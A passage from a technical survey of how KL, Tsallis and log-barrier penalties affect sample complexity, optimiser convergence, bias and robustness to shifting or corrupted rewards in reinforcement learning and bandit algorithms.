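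PRO-RL's guarantees are for reward without the penalty term. It needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples with a quadratic f to come within ε of the reward of the best penalised policy. It needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ to come within ε of the best unpenalised policy, because the penalty has to weaken as ε shrinks. At ε = 0.1, these rates give ten thousand and a million samples, ignoring other factors. With n samples, the error in estimating the objective is of order 1/√n, and this error bounds the squared distance between the learned and ideal ratios. The distance itself is therefore of order n^(−1/4), so reducing it to ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples.

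These are upper bounds for a harder problem than the bandit, so they do not show that learning with strongly convex penalties is slow. The bounds still require the coverage assumption, which Zhan and colleagues call necessary for competing with the optimal policy. Zhan and colleagues can drop the assumption by capping the occupancy ratio and competing only with policies that satisfy the cap, but they note that this guarantee is vacuous if the data cover no good policy.

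### Sequential problems and games under KL

In sequential problems, small differences between the policy and the reference can accumulate over many steps, which can greatly increase the number of samples that proofs require. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) analyses a method that estimates the long-run value of each action without pessimism. For H steps, its sample requirement grows like 1/ε but contains a factor of e^(ηH(H+1)), which is about 60,000 for ten steps even at η = 0.1. The paper also gives a pessimistic version of the method.

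*Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) studies problems where chance affects the next state. With M state–action pairs and an effective horizon of H steps, some of these problems require at least on the order of ηMCH³/ε samples when ε is small. A pessimistic algorithm matches this bound up to logarithmic factors when η is at most 1/(1.4H). For a horizon of 100 steps with rewards of up to 1 per step, that limits η to about 0.007, which is a heavy penalty.

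Liu also examines how well π0 covers the best policy when coverage isn't assumed separately. If transitions are deterministic, as in text generation, the best policy can make a trajectory at most e^(ηH) times as likely as it is under π0. If transitions are random, this limit fails and a power law replaces it. An event with probability p under the best policy then has probability at least of order p raised to a power above 1 under π0. With a power of 1.5, for example, a 1% event could occur in only about 0.1% of the reference data. This guarantee is enough for the pessimistic algorithm to learn under the same heavy penalty without a coverage assumption, though it may need many more samples.

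Liu proves that a learner that uses plain estimates, without pessimism, can lose a constant fraction of the total reward when the penalty is weak and one state has many rarely seen actions, even though C stays constant. The pessimistic algorithm avoids this loss.

For games, several papers obtain 1/n rates under KL without pessimism. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does so for sequential games, and *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) does so for one-step games with contexts. Both assume unilateral concentrability, which means the data must cover the equilibrium and every situation in which one player departs from it. This is much broader than coverage of a single policy, so these proofs replace pessimism with broader data coverage. The bound in *Beyond Pessimism* is proportional to (η + η³)/n times the coverage factor, which avoids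 an exponential dependence on η.

The rate also depends on the kind of equilibrium. For games with more than two players or without directly opposed interests, *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) reports a 1/n rate for Nash equilibria, where players choose independently and none can gain by changing strategy alone. It reports a slower 1/√n rate for coarse correlated equilibria, where a shared signal can coordinate the players.

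## How does the penalty affect the speed of the optimiser?

Even a learner that knows the value of every action, or has good estimates, may have to update its policy more than once to get close to the best one. This section counts those updates, whereas the last two counted observations. In a one-step problem with few actions, one update is enough because the learner can compute the best penalised policy directly. Sequential problems take more updates because changing the policy in one situation changes the value of actions in the situations that lead to it.

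### A penalty inside the Bellman equation

Theorists usually discount future rewards by a factor γ < 1 per step. At γ = 0.99, the weights on all future steps add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the problem behaves roughly like one with 100 steps. Let Q(s, a) be the total discounted value of taking action a in situation s and then following the policy, with later penalties subtracted.

Without a penalty, the best achievable value V(s) is the largest Q(s, a), and the Bellman equation links it to the values of the situations that follow. The theory that Geist and colleagues developed replaces the maximum with the convex conjugate of the penalty h:

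V(s) = max over π of [Σ π(a) Q(s, a) − (1/η) h(π)]

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (average of V over the next situations)

A learner can solve these equations by guessing Q, computing V from it, computing a new Q from V, and repeating. If every value in the guessed Q is wrong by at most 1, then V is also wrong by at most 1, because it is the maximum of weighted averages of Q minus a penalty that doesn't depend on Q. Discounting reduces the error in the new Q to at most γ. At γ = 0.99, about 690 passes cut the error a thousandfold.

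The basic guarantee holds for any convex penalty and for no penalty, so the guaranteed speed is no faster with KL or χ² than with plain reward. The theory covers value iteration, which makes one evaluation pass between policy changes; policy iteration, which fully evaluates each policy before changing it; and the methods in between.

### Two penalties in one update

Policy mirror descent changes the policy more gradually. It combines the two uses of a penalty from the opening section, and each iteration has two steps:

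1. Compute Q for the current policy.
2. In every situation, switch to the policy π that maximises Σ π(a) Q(s, a) − (1/η) h(π) − (1/u) D(π, current policy).

The penalty h is part of the objective, while the distance D only limits the update. Many optimisation papers write η for the step size and τ for the penalty weight, but here the step size is u and the penalty weight is 1/η.

A learner limits its steps mainly because its value estimates are inexact. It makes these estimates from data that the current policy gathered, and as Deshmukh, Chittepu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Convex-Concave Reinforcement Learning*, they are reliable only for nearby policies. TRPO therefore imposes an explicit KL limit, and its successor, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), clips the probability ratios.

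The three-action example from earlier sections shows the two roles. The reference probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1. Both h and D are KL divergences, with h measured from the reference policy and D from the latest policy. The step size u is 2.

| Updates | Fixed penalty, η = 2 | No fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.44, 0.36, 0.20 | 0.28, 0.38, 0.34 |
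| 2 | 0.36, 0.38, 0.27 | 0.07, 0.27, 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.32, 0.38, 0.30 | 0.01, 0.13, 0.86 |
| Limit | 0.28, 0.38, 0.34 | 0, 0, 1 |

In the middle column, each update halves the remaining gap to the limit on a logarithmic scale.

### Faster rates from strong convexity

For concave objectives, N updates of mirror descent leave a shortfall of order 1/√N, and a strongly convex penalty improves this to 1/N. These rates don't automatically carry over to policy optimisation, because the long-run value is not a concave function of the policy. However, the problem can be made convex by changing variables. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) writes the entropy-regularised problem as a linear programme over how often each pair of situation and action occurs, plus a conditional entropy term.

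In *Adaptive Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2019) kept the policy as the variable but changed how the algorithm measures distance, weighting each situation by how often the current policy visits it, with later visits discounted. The gradient of the long-run value contains the same weights, so they cancel and the learner can update each situation separately. This let them prove the 1/√N rate without a penalty and the 1/N rate with one, for both negative entropy and half the squared Euclidean length. They describe this as the first proof in reinforcement learning that regularising the reward speeds up convergence.

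The faster rate applies to the penalised value, and Shani and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty biases the solution. In standard mirror descent theory, the constant in the 1/N bound is proportional to η. As with sample counts, a guarantee on the unpenalised reward requires η to grow like 1/ε, so the number of updates grows like 1/ε², as it does without a penalty.

### Matching the distance to the penalty

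Zhan, Cen and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Mirror Descent for Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, obtained a much faster rate by choosing D to suit h. Their algorithm, generalised policy mirror descent, uses the Bregman divergence that h itself generates. For a KL penalty this is KL again, and for the order-2 Tsallis entropy it is a squared Euclidean distance. With exact values, each update multiplies the bound on the largest error in Q by

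1 − (1 − γ) × u/(η + u)

This is called linear convergence because the error falls by a constant factor per update, which gives a straight line on a logarithmic plot. The number of updates needed to reach an error of ε grows only as log(1/ε).

The curvature of h does not appear in this factor, and the proof requires only that h be convex. The reason is that a matched distance turns the update into an average. Write ξ for the slope of h at the current policy. Up to a constant that does not affect the policy,

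new ξ = η/(η + u) × old ξ + u/(η + u) × ηQ

At the best penalised policy, the slope ξ equals η times the optimal Q. Every update therefore moves ξ a fixed fraction of the way towards its target, and the target improves as Q does. A strongly convex h also guarantees that the policy converges, not just its value.

The weight on the new term also shows why a weak penalty need not slow the optimiser. If the learner raises u in proportion to η, the factor stays the same. In the limit of infinite u, the method becomes the regularised policy iteration of Geist and colleagues, and the factor is γ.

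Zhan and colleagues tested the matched distance on a random problem with 200 states and 50 actions. Each action led to one of 20 randomly chosen states with equal probability, and each reward was the product of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The penalty was the negative Tsallis entropy of order 2 with a weight of 0.001, so η was 1,000. Their algorithm converged faster, on average over five runs, than Lan's earlier policy mirror descent, whose main version limits updates by KL.

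The curvature of KL along an action is one over the action's probability, so it grows without limit as the probability shrinks, while the curvature of this Tsallis penalty stays at 2. Lan's proof of linear convergence assumes the penalty curves at least as much as some multiple of KL, which rules out Tsallis entropy. In a second test, where the penalty kept the probabilities of ten state–action pairs below 0.1, Lan's method stalled at an error of about 0.01 while the matched method kept converging.

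Both tests measured error on the penalised problem and held the penalty fixed while changing the distance. They support matching D to h but give no reason to prefer Tsallis entropy to Shannon entropy.

### One value update per policy update

Computing Q for the current policy can take hundreds of Bellman passes, all of which count as a single update in the rates above. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) removed most of this work in *Fast Regularized Policy Mirror Descent with One-Step TD Updates*. Their learner keeps a running estimate of Q and improves it after each policy change with one temporal-difference (TD) update, which moves the estimate towards the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next.

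If the learner knows the rewards and transitions and updates every entry fully, the error shrinks by a constant factor at each policy update, even with stale estimates. The factor is the larger of γ and η/(η + u). This table shows roughly how many policy updates each bound implies for a thousandfold reduction in error at γ = 0.99, ignoring differences in the starting constants.

| Step size u | Full evaluation (Zhan and colleagues) | One TD update (Chen and colleagues) |
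|---|---|---|
| 0.01η | 70,000 | 690 |
| 0.1η | 7,600 | 690 |
| η | 1,400 | 690 |
| No limit | 690 | 690 |

The table compares proven results, and full evaluation doesn't make the algorithm slower. The columns also measure slightly different errors. The left column gives the largest error in Q, and the right column gives the average shortfall over the situations that the best policy visits in the long run.

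Chen and colleagues also show that, without a penalty, a constant step size gives an average shortfall of order 1/N. If each step is at least 1/γ times as large as the last, the shortfall is multiplied by γ at each update, as it is with a penalty. So when values are exact, the benefit of a penalty is that it allows linear convergence with a constant step size.

They prove that a learner with data from a single unbroken run of some other policy reaches a penalised shortfall of ε after on the order of 1/((1 − γ)⁵σε) transitions, where σ is the long-run frequency of the rarest state–action pair. This result does require h to be strongly convex in the ℓ1 norm. Lan had already obtained the same dependence on ε using a simulator that can restart from any state. The constants are very large in both cases. With 10,000 equally common state–action pairs, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the expression above equals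 10¹⁵.

### How repeated KL penalties average out errors

Value estimates usually contain errors, so linear convergence stops short of the exact solution. For regularised policy iteration, where u has no limit, Zhan and colleagues bound the final error in Q by 2γe/(1 − γ)², where e is the largest evaluation error. At γ = 0.99 and e = 0.001, the bound is 19.8, compared with a maximum total discounted reward of 100 when each reward is at most 1.

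Curvature matters again here. If h is 1-strongly convex in the ℓ1 norm, as negative Shannon entropy is, the floor at any step size is

γ × [2e/(1 − γ) + ηγe²/(1 − γ)²]

At η = 1 this is only 0.21, because the term with the squared horizon now multiplies the squared error. At η = 1,000 it is about 10, so a weak penalty loses much of the benefit. For Tsallis entropy of order 2 with 50 actions, the strong convexity constant is 1/25, which makes the second term 25 times as large.

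These floors assume that the errors all push in the worst direction. Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues (2020), in *Leverage the Average*, showed that KL updates do better when errors vary from one update to the next. Without a fixed penalty, the policy after k updates is proportional to

π0(a) × e^(u × sum of the k estimates of Q(s, a))

The sum of the k estimates is k times their average, so the policy depends on the whole history. If the errors are independent, the error in the average shrinks like 1/√k. An ordinary learner that acts only on its latest estimate does not get this reduction.

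Vieillard and colleagues derive a performance bound that contains this averaged error and grows in proportion to the horizon, 1/(1 − γ), instead of its square. At γ = 0.99, the factor is 100 instead of 10,000. According to NeurIPS's meta-review of *Leverage the Average* (2020), KL regularisation ensures convergence when errors are independent and centred on zero, whereas standard approximate dynamic programming does not. Averaging cannot remove a systematic error, though, so if a neural network overestimates the same action every time, the average will too.

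With a fixed penalty, the formula for ξ above gives a weighted average in which older estimates gradually lose weight. If Q is steady and the errors are independent and equal in size, averaging reduces the typical error to 58% of its original size at u = η and to 7% at u = 0.01η. Smaller steps average over more estimates, and the table above suggests that they need not slow convergence much, although that rate assumes exact values. The formula holds for any penalty with a matched distance, so the averaging isn't specific to KL, but the bound with the linear horizon is a result about KL.

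### Why softmax policy gradients can be slow

Mirror descent changes probabilities directly. A neural network instead produces a score for each action, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training moves the scores along the gradient of the objective, and this can be far slower than mirror descent.

Suppose answer A has reward 0, answer B has reward 1, and the policy gives B a probability of one in a million. The gradient with respect to B's score is the product of the two answers' probabilities, about 10⁻⁶. With a step size of 1, plain gradient ascent needs about 500,000 updates to make the answers equally likely. KL mirror descent with u = 1 needs 14 updates, because each one adds 1 to the logarithm of the odds.

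An entropy or KL penalty pushes very small probabilities back up, but the softmax multiplies that push by the same tiny probability. Labbi and colleagues measure the problem with an inequality of the form

(length of the gradient)² ≥ μ × (shortfall on the penalised objective)

If μ is large, the gradient can be small only near the optimum. For softmax with a KL penalty, the guaranteed μ is proportional to the penalty weight and to the square of the smallest action probability. The algorithm keeps that probability above a threshold by raising any that fall too low, which never reduces the penalised value. But under KL the threshold has the form e^(−cη), where η is the inverse of the penalty weight and c depends on the problem, so the guaranteed μ is exponentially small in η.

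To fix this, they replace the softmax with the optimal-policy formula for another f-divergence, π0(a) × (f′)⁻¹(θ(a) − λ), where θ(a) is the score, and use the same f in the penalty. They call this map the f-softargmax. The constant μ then depends on π0(a)/f″(x), the weight used in an earlier section to measure sensitivity to reward errors. For an action whose score is so low that f′(x) is 20 below its value at x = 1, 1/f″(x) is e⁻²⁰ (about 2 × 10⁻⁹) under KL, but 1/1,331 under the α-divergence with α = ½, which belongs to the family they call Tsallis.

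Labbi and colleagues then weaken the penalty as the target accuracy ε shrinks, which gives guarantees in plain reward. For 0 < α < 1, their bound on the number of samples is polynomial in 1/ε, the horizon and the other problem constants. For softmax with KL, it is exponential. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1, and a minimum of 0.1 for both the reference probabilities and the probability of starting in each situation, the exponential factor in the KL bound is 10^100,000, ignoring constants. The corresponding factor for α = ½ is 10⁶⁸. Both factors are too large for the bounds to be useful in planning a real training run. Even with the best α, the bound grows like 1/ε¹².

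The KL figure is also only an upper bound. A known exponential lower bound applies to softmax gradients without a penalty, but nobody has shown that softmax with an entropy penalty must be equally slow. Mirror descent solves the same penalised problem quickly, so the KL penalty alone does not explain the slowness. Natural policy gradient methods are equally fast with softmax scores because they rescale the gradient, but this takes a lot of computation for large models.

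The theory excludes penalties with α above 1, including χ². These penalties produce exact zeros, which make the map from scores to policies non-smooth.

Labbi and colleagues put the Tsallis map and penalty into PPO and ran 25 seeds per setting, using the best penalty weight and step size for each α. On CartPole, where the learner balances a pole on a cart, values of α below 1 did slightly better than standard PPO, and their advantage grew as the researchers added noise to the reward. DeepSea is a grid in which only one sequence of left and right moves reaches the reward. On its largest versions, with 40 and 50 moves, α = 0.7 did best. These are gains in actual return, but the researchers changed the map and the penalty together, so the results don't show how much the penalty contributed.

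### How much bias a penalty adds

All the linear rates lead to the best penalised policy, so the reward that this policy gives up matters as much as the speed. For an entropy bonus the bound takes two lines. Let S be the largest possible entropy. The best penalised policy collects a bonus of at most S/η per step, the best unpenalised policy collects at least zero, and the first policy has the higher total. Its loss of true reward is therefore at most

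S/(η(1 − γ))

With 50 actions, S is log 50 ≈ 3.91 for Shannon entropy and 1 − 1/50 = 0.98 for Tsallis entropy of order 2. The same weight therefore allows about four times as much bias under Shannon entropy. The gap widens with the number of actions, as it did for the earlier one-step bounds.

A simple family of problems shows how much of this bias can occur. Suppose that actions do not affect the next situation, and that in every situation one action has a higher reward than the other 49, by the same gap. This table uses η = 1,000, as in the experiment by Zhan and colleagues, and γ = 0.99.

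| | Shannon | Tsallis, order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bound on lost reward | 0.39 | 0.098 |
| Loss at the worst gap | 0.21 | 0.049 |
| Loss at a gap of 0.01 | 0.002 | 0 |

The worst gap is about 0.003 for Shannon entropy and 0.001 for Tsallis entropy. When the gap is much larger than the penalty weight, both penalties barely affect the best action, and the bound is much too loose.

A fair comparison of speed would give Shannon entropy about a quarter of the Tsallis weight, so that both have the same bound on bias. This adjustment hardly slows mirror descent with exact values and a matched distance, because the learner can take larger steps to compensate. It can slow softmax policy gradients considerably, because η appears in the exponent of the guarantee, and quadrupling η raises the factor e^(−cη) to the fourth power.

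## Which penalty works best when rewards can change or be corrupted?

The results so far assume that each action's expected reward stays fixed. On a news site, however, a headline that attracts readers today may bore them tomorrow, and a competitor may click on bad headlines to mislead the learner. Theorists also use penalties in these problems, but only to keep the learner stable, so they calculate regret from the actual reward, without the penalty. Tsallis entropy of order ½ has the best all-round guarantees for bandits, but the log-barrier has better ones when the best action almost never fails.

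### Follow the regularised leader

Papers on this problem usually use losses between 0 and 1, where a loss is 1 minus the reward. In each of T rounds, the environment sets a loss for each of K actions, and the learner picks one action and sees only that action's loss. Regret is the learner's expected total loss minus that of the best single action. Each action's losses come from a fixed distribution in the stochastic setting and can follow any pattern in the adversarial setting.

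A simple rule is to pick the action with the lowest total loss so far. Suppose the losses are 0.5, 0, 1, 0, 1, … for action A and 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … for action B. Even if the learner sees both losses after each round, from round 2 onwards the rule always picks the action that is about to lose 1. The learner therefore loses 1 in almost every round, although always playing the same action would lose 1 in only about half of them.

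Follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL) avoids these abrupt switches by adding a penalty h that is smallest for the uniform policy:

next policy = the π that minimises Σ π(a) L̂(a) + (1/η) h(π)

Here L̂(a) is the total estimated loss of action a. Each round, the learner divides the loss it saw by the probability of the action it took, and records zero for the other actions. If an action has probability 0.1 and loss 0.5, the estimate is 5 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, so it is correct on average. Estimates for rare actions are very noisy, which is why the curvature of h matters.

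### Range and stability

Let V be the highest value of −Σ π(a) L̂(a) − (1/η) h(π), which is the convex conjugate of the penalty at the current estimates. Each round, V falls by the learner's expected estimated loss minus the gap between the conjugate and its tangent, the same gap that measured the cost of estimation errors earlier. V starts at −(1/η) × (minimum of h), and for any action a* it ends no lower than −L̂(a*) − (1/η) h(a*). Adding up the rounds gives

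regret ≤ (range of h)/η + sum of the gaps

The sum of the gaps is the stability term. It measures the cost of choosing a policy before seeing the round's loss. For the three penalties below, each gap is at most (η/2) Σ (estimated loss)²/h″, where h″ is the second derivative of the action's own term in h. The square of an estimate averages loss²/π(a), so the expected gap is at most

(η/2) Σ loss(a)²/(π(a) h″(π(a)))

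For negative entropy, h″ = 1/π, so the sum is at most K. Over T rounds, the regret is therefore at most (log K)/η + ηKT/2, where log K is the penalty's range. This bound is smallest when η = √(2 log K/(KT)), which makes it √(2KT log K). The other two bounds follow in the same way.

| Penalty h | Range | h″ | Largest gap per round | Regret bound | K = 100, T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
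| Negative entropy, Σ π log π | log K | 1/π | ηK/2 | √(2KT log K) | 30,300 |
| Tsallis of order ½, −4 Σ √π | Below 4√K | 1/π^(3/2) | η√K/2 | √(8KT) | 28,300 |
| Log-barrier, −Σ log π | About K log T | 1/π² | η/2 | √(2KT log T) | 52,600 |

The log-barrier is infinite for a policy that always takes one action, so its range is calculated using a comparison policy that gives every action a probability of at least 1/T. This substitution adds at most about K to the regret.

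A penalty that curves more sharply near zero improves stability, because the probabilities of rare actions respond less to noisy reward estimates, but it also has a larger range. Tsallis entropy balances stability against range and gives a regret bound of order √(KT), with no logarithmic factor. No algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The advantage over entropy is small, and with the constants in the table, the Tsallis bound is lower only when there are more than about 55 actions.

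The log-barrier's curvature also keeps regret low when the best action has a small total loss. With this penalty, the sum reduces to Σ π(a) loss(a)², which is at most the learner's expected loss. If the best action's total loss is L, tuning η gives regret of about √(2KL log T) plus smaller terms. With ten actions, a million rounds and L = 1,000, that is about 530, compared with 8,900 for the Tsallis bound. Under negative entropy, the sum weights the losses of all K actions equally, so it can stay large even when the learner almost always picks a good one.

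### Why order ½ suits both settings

*Tsallis-INF* (Zimmert and Seldin, 2018) showed that FTRL with Tsallis entropy of order ½ is near-optimal in both settings and needs no advance information about which one applies. The algorithm, also called Tsallis-INF, lowers η in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the round number.

In the stochastic setting, let Δ be the gap between a bad action's mean loss and the best action's. A learner should take the bad action with probability of about 1/(Δ²t) in round t. Trying it much less often leaves too high a risk of misidentifying the best action, while trying it more often wastes rounds. After t rounds, the estimated losses differ by about Δt, which gives these approximate probabilities with η = 2/√t, Δ = 0.1 and t = 1,000,000:

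- Negative entropy gives e^(−ηΔt) = e⁻²⁰⁰, which is far too little exploration.
- Tsallis entropy gives 4/(ηΔt)² = 0.01%, which is exactly 1/(Δ²t).
- The log-barrier gives 1/(ηΔt) = 0.5%, which is 50 times too much.

For other orders of Tsallis entropy, the penalty would need a different weight for each action, and the right weights depend on the unknown gaps.

This calculation ignores noise, which is large enough to hide the gaps. Zimmert and Seldin's proof therefore never estimates them. Under Tsallis entropy, an action's contributions to the range and stability terms both shrink like √π(a), so for some constant c

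regret ≤ c × sum over rounds and bad actions of √(π(a)/t)

In the stochastic setting, regret also equals the sum of Δ(a)π(a) over the same rounds and actions. Doubling the first expression and subtracting the second leaves another upper bound on regret, in which each term is

2c√(π(a)/t) − Δ(a)π(a) ≤ c²/(Δ(a)t)

Summing 1/t over T rounds gives regret of order Σ (log T)/Δ(a). This self-bounding argument fails for negative entropy with the same learning rate because an action's contribution to the stability term doesn't shrink with its probability.

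With the basic loss estimates, Zimmert and Seldin prove a regret bound of 4√(KT) + 1 for any losses. For K = 10 actions, T = 100 million rounds and gaps of 0.1, this bound is about 126,000, while their bound for stochastic losses is about 7,800. A less noisy loss estimate brings the leading constant in the stochastic bound within a factor of two of the best possible when mean losses are near ½ and gaps are small.

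Guarantees that cover both stochastic and adversarial rewards are usually called *best of both worlds*. They depend on comparing the learner with the action that is best in expectation. Zimmert and Seldin cite a proof that no algorithm can be optimal in both settings under some stricter definitions of adversarial regret. The stochastic proof requires a unique best action, but this may not matter in practice, because regret did not rise when Zimmert and Seldin added copies of the best action in a simulation. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Proof for Tsallis-INF without Fenchel Conjugates* (2025) gives a proof that doesn't use these conjugates.

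### Experiments with shifting losses

Zimmert and Seldin ran 100 repetitions of 10 million rounds for several gaps and numbers of actions. With fixed mean losses, Thompson sampling, a standard method for stochastic bandits, had the lowest regret. Tsallis-INF with the less noisy estimates was close behind, and clearly outperformed UCB1, a standard optimistic method, and Exp3, which uses negative entropy. They ruled out an earlier log-barrier algorithm for practical use because its regret was so large.

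In a second experiment, every action's mean loss switched between a high and a low level, but the best action stayed better than the others by Δ. Each phase lasted 1.6 times as long as the one before. Thompson sampling and UCB1 had almost linear regret, probably because an action's observed average loss depended on when they had tried it. The switches hardly affected the FTRL methods. This supports regularised methods in general more than Tsallis entropy in particular, since Exp3 and the log-barrier algorithm were robust too.

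Rewards shift in a similar way when they come from comparisons between pairs of answers. Zimmert and Seldin consider two copies of Tsallis-INF that each choose an answer and record a loss if the other's answer wins. As one copy improves, every answer the other could choose becomes less likely to win. If the chance of winning depends linearly on the difference in quality, the differences between answers' chances of winning stay fixed, so total regret still grows like log T when there is a unique best answer.

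### How much damage can corruption do?

Suppose an attacker alters the losses in an otherwise stochastic problem. Let C be the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change to any action's loss. Zimmert and Seldin prove that the regret of Tsallis-INF is at most of order

U + √(UC), where U = Σ (log T)/Δ(a)

With ten actions, gaps of 0.1 and a million rounds, U is about 1,240. If C is 10,000, the corruption term is about 3,500, ignoring constants. The corruption term in an earlier bound, of order U + KC, would be 100,000.

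This regret is measured on the altered losses. If the attacker changes only the feedback, not the true losses, the learner's regret on the true losses can be larger by up to 2C. Some extra loss of order C is unavoidable. With a gap of Δ between two actions, an attacker can make them look identical for C/Δ rounds. Either action could be the better one, and in at least one of those two cases the learner picks the worse action in about half of those rounds and loses about C/2.

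The √C term therefore gives little protection against a reward that is wrong in the same way every round. If the error is 0.05 per round, then C = 0.05T, and Tsallis-INF would learn the best action for the wrong reward.

### Sequential decisions

Dann, Wei and Zimmert (2023), in *Best of Both Worlds Policy Optimization*, extended these guarantees to sequential problems. A learner plays T episodes of H steps, with S situations in total and K actions available in each situation. The losses can change between episodes, but the transitions between situations stay fixed. *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that low regret is impossible in general if an adversary can also choose the transitions freely.

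The algorithm runs a separate copy of FTRL in each situation. The loss of an action is the estimated total loss from that point to the end of the episode. To keep these estimates correct on average, the learner also divides them by the probability of reaching the situation. The stability term is therefore about a hundred times as large in a situation that the learner reaches in 1% of episodes, and the best policy might reach that situation in every episode.

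The learner therefore subtracts a bonus from the estimated losses of actions that lead to rarely visited situations. The bonus is roughly the regret that FTRL could incur in those situations in the current episode. With the bonus, the bound on total regret weights each situation by how often the learner visits it, instead of by how often the best policy does.

This table gives the main terms of the bounds, leaving out logarithms. L is the total loss of the policy the learner is compared with, and Δ(s,a) is the gap for action a in situation s.

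| Penalty and setting | Known transitions | Unknown transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Tsallis, adversarial | √(H³SKT) | √(H⁴S²KT) |
| Tsallis, stochastic | Σ H²/Δ(s,a) | H⁴S²K/(smallest gap) |
| Log-barrier, adversarial | √(H²SKL) | Not proved |
| Log-barrier, stochastic | Σ H²/Δ(s,a) | Not proved |

With known transitions, corruption again increases the stochastic bound from U to U + √(UC). Dann and colleagues also obtained both kinds of guarantee with Shannon entropy, but those bounds contain extra logarithms.

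The guarantees are much weaker when the transitions are unknown. The learner has to consider every set of transitions that fits the data, and it needs a second bonus for the estimation error. With 100 situations, five actions, ten steps and gaps of 0.1, the adversarial Tsallis bound falls below the largest possible regret, HT, after 5,000 episodes if the transitions are known and after 5 million if they are unknown. The stochastic bound rises from 400,000 to 5 billion. These figures leave out logarithms and lower-order terms.

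The comparison policy's loss L is at most HT, so the log-barrier bound is never much worse than the Tsallis bound, and it is ten times smaller when L is 1% of HT. However, the bonus can become large enough to destabilise the updates. When this is a risk, the algorithm inserts a virtual episode, in which it takes no real actions and only lowers a learning rate. The number of virtual episodes grows only like (log T)².

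An alternative is to regularise how often the policy visits each situation and action. Jin, Huang and Luo (2021), in *The best of both worlds*, did this with Tsallis entropy plus a small log-barrier term. For known transitions, their adversarial bound is √(HSKT), which is H times smaller than the Tsallis bound in the table. But the method requires solving a large convex optimisation problem in each episode, which *Data- and Variance-dependent Regret Bounds for Online Tabular MDPs* (2026) says limits its use at scale.

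### Improvements since 2025

Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi (2026) proved in *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* that separate updates in each situation can exploit easy losses when the transitions are unknown, a question Dann and colleagues had left open. Their version of FTRL adds a prediction of the next loss, and its bonus shrinks when the predictions are accurate. Regret is lower if the comparison policy has a very low or very high total loss, if losses stay near a fixed baseline, or if they change slowly.

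The bound also contains a term for learning the transitions, and Li and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid such a term, even if the losses never change. The extra adaptivity weakens the stochastic guarantee. When the learner sees only the losses it incurs, the guarantee's main term is H²S⁴K/(smallest gap), which is 100 times larger than the bound from Dann and colleagues in the example with 100 situations.

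Schlisselberg, Cohen and Mansour (2026), in *Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs*, returned to negative entropy and improved the worst-case bound for known transitions to √(H²SKT). Under negative entropy, the stability term depends on the variance of the long-run values across actions. Earlier proofs replaced this variance with the average of the squared values, which is larger. The variances over an episode add up to at most about H², while the squares can add up to H³, so keeping the variance gives a tighter bound. Schlisselberg and colleagues also choose a bonus that exactly matches the stability term. For H = 100, the bound improves by a factor of ten, more than the difference between entropy and Tsallis entropy in the bandit bounds for any realistic number of actions.

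Tsallis entropy also works when the learner sees only the total loss of each episode. For this setting, *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs* (2025) proves a √T regret bound for adversarial losses and a bound of the form U + √(UC), plus a logarithmic term, for stochastic losses with corruption.

### Too many situations to list

If there are too many situations to treat separately, the learner has to generalise between them. In *Refined Regret for Adversarial MDPs with Linear Function Approximation*, Dai, Luo and colleagues (2023) assume that the long-run loss of every action is a weighted sum of d known features. The learner estimates the weights from the features it has seen, and the resulting loss estimates can be extremely negative.

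Under negative entropy, large negative loss estimates can change the policy too sharply. If η times an action's estimated loss is −100, the odds of that action rise by a factor of e¹⁰⁰. Under the log-barrier, the same estimate raises an action's probability from 0.1% to only about 0.11%. The usual proof for negative entropy therefore requires η times the loss to stay above −1, but Dai and colleagues prove a similar bound for the log-barrier without this requirement.

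This allowed Dai and colleagues to improve the regret from order T^(2/3) to H³√(dKT), provided the learner has a simulator that can sample the next situation after any action. The factor √K, where K is the number of actions, comes from the log-barrier's range and would be too large if each possible response of a language model were an action. They removed it by returning to negative entropy with a new loss estimate that cannot become as negative. That estimate needs extra samples, which add regret unless they come from a simulator. For problems without a simulator, where the transitions are also linear in the features, they therefore kept the log-barrier and proved a bound of order T^(8/9). Ignoring other factors, this is 100 million after a billion episodes, compared with about 32,000 for a √T bound.

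## Which reward errors does a penalty guard against in theory?

When a penalty is measured from a fixed reference policy, maximising the penalised reward is equivalent to preparing for an imagined adversary who lowers the rewards but is penalised for each change, by an amount that depends on the policy's penalty. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) proved a general version of this result in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, whose title is a common summary of it. The guarantee protects much better against some reward errors than others.

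### The price of an error

Let r̂ be the reward used in training, r the true reward and Δ = r̂ − r the error, so a positive Δ(a) means that training overrates action a. As before, H(π) is the penalty term and its convex conjugate H* is the best penalised value for given rewards. If the errors themselves were the rewards, no policy could do better than H*(Δ):

Σ π(a) Δ(a) − H(π) ≤ H*(Δ)

Substituting r̂ − r for Δ and rearranging gives

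Σ π(a) r(a) ≥ [Σ π(a) r̂(a) − H(π)] − H*(Δ)

The left side is the true expected reward, and the bracketed term is J, the penalised value on the training reward. The error can therefore make the true reward fall below J by at most H*(Δ).

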